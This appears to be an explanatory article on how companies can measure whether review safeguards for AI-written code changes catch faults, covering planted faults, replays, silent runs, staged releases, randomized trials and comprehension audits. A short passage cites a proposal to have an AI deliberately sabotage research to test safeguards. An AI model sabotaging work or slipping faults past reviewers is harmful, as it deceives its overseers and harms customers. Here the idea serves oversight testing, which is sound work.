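A company that makes engineers explain their changes before review will want to know whether fewer customers are overcharged as a result. Researchers can plant faults in a laboratory study and count how many the reviewers find, but the reviewers aren't doing their ordinary work. When reviewers do their ordinary work in production, nobody has a list of the faults to compare with what they find. Most companies therefore need several methods, starting with those that can't hurt customers.

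### What to count

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong changes that reviewers stop | Requires knowing which changes are wrong |
| False alarm rate | Share of right changes that reviewers stop | Some "false alarms" are real faults nobody had found |
| Reviewer time | Minutes spent reading and testing | Falls if people stop reading |
| Waiting time | Hours from opening a pull request to merging it | Falls if changes skip review |
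| Reverts | Share of merged changes that someone later undoes | Misses faults that people fix another way or never notice |
| Incidents | Share of changes that cause a production incident | Too rare for small teams to compare |
| Understanding | Reviewers' answers to questions about the code, without AI help | Knowledge may fade soon after the test |

The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Less reviewer time or a shorter wait is an improvement only if the catch rate does not fall.

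Companies seldom measure understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on productivity and on how often people intervene in agents' work, but none on whether staff understand that work. It proposes audits in which an independent party picks a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understands a key part, development of that part stops until someone does. A smaller company could ask the reviewer of the shipping fix, a week later, what shipping charge applies to an order of exactly $50.

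### Planted faults and old bugs

Planting faults is the most direct way to measure what share of them reviewers catch. The result applies only to the kinds of faults researchers thought to plant, and reviewers usually know they are being tested. Reviewers who find a fault in every second change also have more reason to keep looking than those who find one in fifty. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers reduced that problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command.

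A company can also plant faults in real work. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to direct an AI to sabotage a company's research and see whether the usual safeguards catch it. A team that tries this with pull requests must make sure the planted faults can't merge even if someone approves them.

A replay instead uses real faults, by having the safeguard review old changes whose faults have since come to light. For part of their benchmark of 1,000 review tasks, Yang and colleagues started from bug fixes and traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that had introduced them. They deleted all later history so that an agent could not look up the fix. They checked 40 of the collected bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

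A replay covers only faults that somebody has found. In the benchmark, the best agent reported about six problems per review, while each task had one known bug. The other reports might be false alarms or real faults that nobody has noticed, so the benchmark provides no false alarm rate. It also doesn't fairly compare agents with people. Human reviewers "caught" 50% of the bugs only because the researchers took half of the tasks from bugs that people had found before merging.

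### Silent operation and staged release

A company can run a safeguard silently, recording its verdicts on new changes while people decide as usual. The company can then see how many changes the tool would let through and how often its verdicts differ from reviewers' decisions, and a wrong verdict does no harm. Vercel ran its risk classifier this way at first, for about five cents per change.

The tool and the reviewer may approve the same faulty change, so their agreement doesn't establish that the change is sound. A second person should examine the disagreements and a random sample of the changes that both approved. Running the tool with its verdicts hidden also can't show how reviewers will behave once they see the verdicts. They might search less carefully, as some reviewers seem to do when an AI gives them a list of problems.

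In a staged release, the safeguard makes real decisions about some changes, and the company decides beforehand when to stop. If the threshold is too high, the trial can continue despite a large increase in reverts. Vercel's trial would have ended at a revert rate above 5.1%, but the low-risk changes that people still reviewed had a rate of only 0.39%. If skipping review had made reverts of such changes ten times as common, the rate would have been 3.9%, too low to end the trial under this rule. Vercel also set a stricter limit of 1% for the changes that skipped review.

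Nobody reverted any of those 671 changes, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. With no reverts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval simplifies to:

z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ (671 + 3.84) = 0.57%

Here n is the number of changes and z is 1.96. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.6%, or one revert in 175 changes. The same method gives an overlapping range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the low-risk changes that people reviewed.

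### Random assignment in production

Meta and Vercel chose safer changes to skip human review, and more data can't correct for that selection. Adams and colleagues report that chance is an extremely unlikely explanation for RADAR's low revert rate, but selection could still explain it. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a difference in outcomes is much more likely to come from the safeguard.

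Meta ran randomized trials of another review tool, which turns reviewers' comments into proposed patches. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when the tool displayed more patches, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Total time in review rose by 3.0%, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). In a second trial, the tool still showed the patches to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and reviews did not slow down. These results concern time, and a faster review may not catch as many faults.

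Companies can measure review time in a fairly short trial because every change has one. Incidents are much rarer. Suppose that 0.1% of changes cause an incident, and a company wants to know whether merging without human review would double this to 0.2%. Each group needs this many changes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two incident rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The calculation is:

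7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

With 23,500 changes in each group, the company should expect about 24 incidents in one group and 47 in the other. Vercel's codebase receives about 400 pull requests a week, so the trial would take more than two years even if it included all of them. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 diffs a day, so Meta could collect enough changes in about two days and then wait for the incidents to appear.

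Most teams will never be able to detect a doubling of incidents this way. Measuring how often reviewers catch planted faults is far easier. By the same formula, detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 50% takes about 385 decisions on faulty changes in each group, if the decisions are independent.

Random assignment can also miss effects that spread between the groups. If half of all changes skip review, reviewers have more time for the other half and may catch more faults in it. The trial would then compare no review with unusually careful review.

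### Why reverts miss slow harm

Once a safeguard is in general use, a company can keep counting reverts and incidents with little effort. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing that change is the best remedy. A mistake in the delivery charge for orders of exactly $50 could easily go unnoticed, because few orders come to that amount and few of the customers who place them will complain. If an engineer discovers the mistake four months later, other code may depend on the change, so she will probably correct the line instead of reverting the change.

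Rapid growth in the number of merged changes can make the revert rate look better than it is. Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, always one month after merging them. It merges 1,000 changes in March and 1,500 in April. In April it reverts 20 of the March changes, which is 1.3% of April's total, although the code is no better. The team can avoid this distortion by measuring the share of each month's changes that it reverts within a fixed period, such as 90 days after merging.

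Some harm never leads to a revert because the code works but is hard to maintain. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that code needed more rework to meet projects' standards after GitHub Copilot arrived. The projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less themselves.

The harm may appear only when someone has to build on the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students, coding agents raised productivity but lowered understanding. The agents' code was useful at first, but students who understood it less found it harder to extend. To detect more of this delayed harm, a company could record each defect's severity and how long it took to discover, as Chan and others also propose. It would still learn about the harm only after it had happened.

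### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise.

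Human review declined over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

It is unclear whether the company lost anything by reducing human review, because AI review reached everyone at about the same time and no comparable group kept the old process. Faults might have become more common as human review declined, with AI reviewers catching the extra ones, or newer models might have written better code.

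The data are better suited to measuring output. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. They estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Output rose by more than that, but they can't tell how much of the rest also came from AI. The 1.5 estimate is itself uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The researchers could largely rule out that developers had just split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

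Detailed records can also show when an overall figure is misleading. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that threshold then fell. But among pull requests with a written human review, the threshold was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed these reviews.

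The flat revert share is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is still unclear whether more faults got through. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer increased 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

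In one indirect test, developers who merged an AI-written pull request were more likely to open a bug fix within a week than after merging another pull request. But they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount, which suggests that they were busier rather than repairing worse code. The test could easily miss a real increase in faults, because the records did not link each fix to the code it repaired, and about 45% of pull requests were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same developer.

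### Whether people understand code they wrote with AI

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) directly measured one possible source of slow harm. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without, and had up to 75 minutes for each.

After each task, a language model wrote questions about that participant's own code, such as where the code performed a certain step or what would go wrong without a certain test. The researchers removed trivial and unclear questions. Participants then had 20 minutes to answer, and could look at their code but not use AI or the web.

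| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion (median, out of 100) | 84 | 35 |
| Questions answered correctly (median) | 87.5% | 100% |

After adjusting for the task, the amount of code, experience and other factors, the researchers estimate that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). That loss is modest compared with the gain in output, but it may be larger when AI does more of the work. On the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch, master's students averaged 55% correct with AI and 93% without, though only about a dozen students did that task.

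Participants answered immediately and with the code in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show what they would remember a month later. They were also authors rather than reviewers. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compares people's understanding of code they wrote themselves, code they wrote with a language model, and code they had never seen. Its design could also help measure reviewers' understanding. To keep participants from studying the code unusually closely, the researchers don't reveal at first that they will test understanding.

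A company could similarly give the same questions about a change to its reviewers and to colleagues who never saw it. If both groups answered equally well, the review would have done little to spread knowledge of the code.

### Testing an explanation feature

Suppose a company wants to know whether reviewers should see an agent's explanation of its change. The experiment has to vary two things: whether reviewers see the explanation, and whether the change is right. Gao and colleagues varied the explanations but measured how often participants agreed with the AI, not how often they caught its mistakes. These invented results illustrate why the experiment needs wrong changes as well as right ones:

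| Share of changes accepted | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right changes | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong changes | 50% | 60% | 35% |

The persuasive explanation makes reviewers accept both correct and incorrect changes more often, so the share of incorrect changes they catch falls from 50% to 40%. The useful explanation raises that share to 65%, and reviewers also reject fewer correct changes. If the test included only correct changes, the persuasive explanation would seem better, because reviewers would make the correct decision 90% of the time.

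The experiment could work like this:

1. The researchers collect a large pool of changes that agents wrote for a codebase the reviewers know. Some contain real mistakes by the agents, and none of the reviewers has seen any of the changes before.
2. The agent explains every change, right or wrong, and nobody edits the explanations.
3. Each reviewer gets 12 right changes and 4 wrong ones in random order. Half of each kind come with the explanation, and every change appears equally often with and without it.
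4. The reviewer accepts or rejects each change, names any fault, and rates her confidence. A rejection counts as a catch only if she names the actual fault.
5. A week later, she answers questions about the code without AI help.

Ninety reviewers would make 180 decisions on wrong changes with the explanation and 180 without. By the formula above, about 170 of each are enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%. The experiment may need more reviewers, because decisions by the same person are not independent. One wrong change in four is more than many teams would see, so reviewers might be unusually alert. A lower share would be more realistic but would require more reviewers or longer sessions.

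The company should decide in advance which result would justify releasing the feature, such as a clearly higher catch rate with no meaningful rise in false alarms or review time. If reviewers become more confident but their catch rate doesn't rise, it should leave the explanation out.
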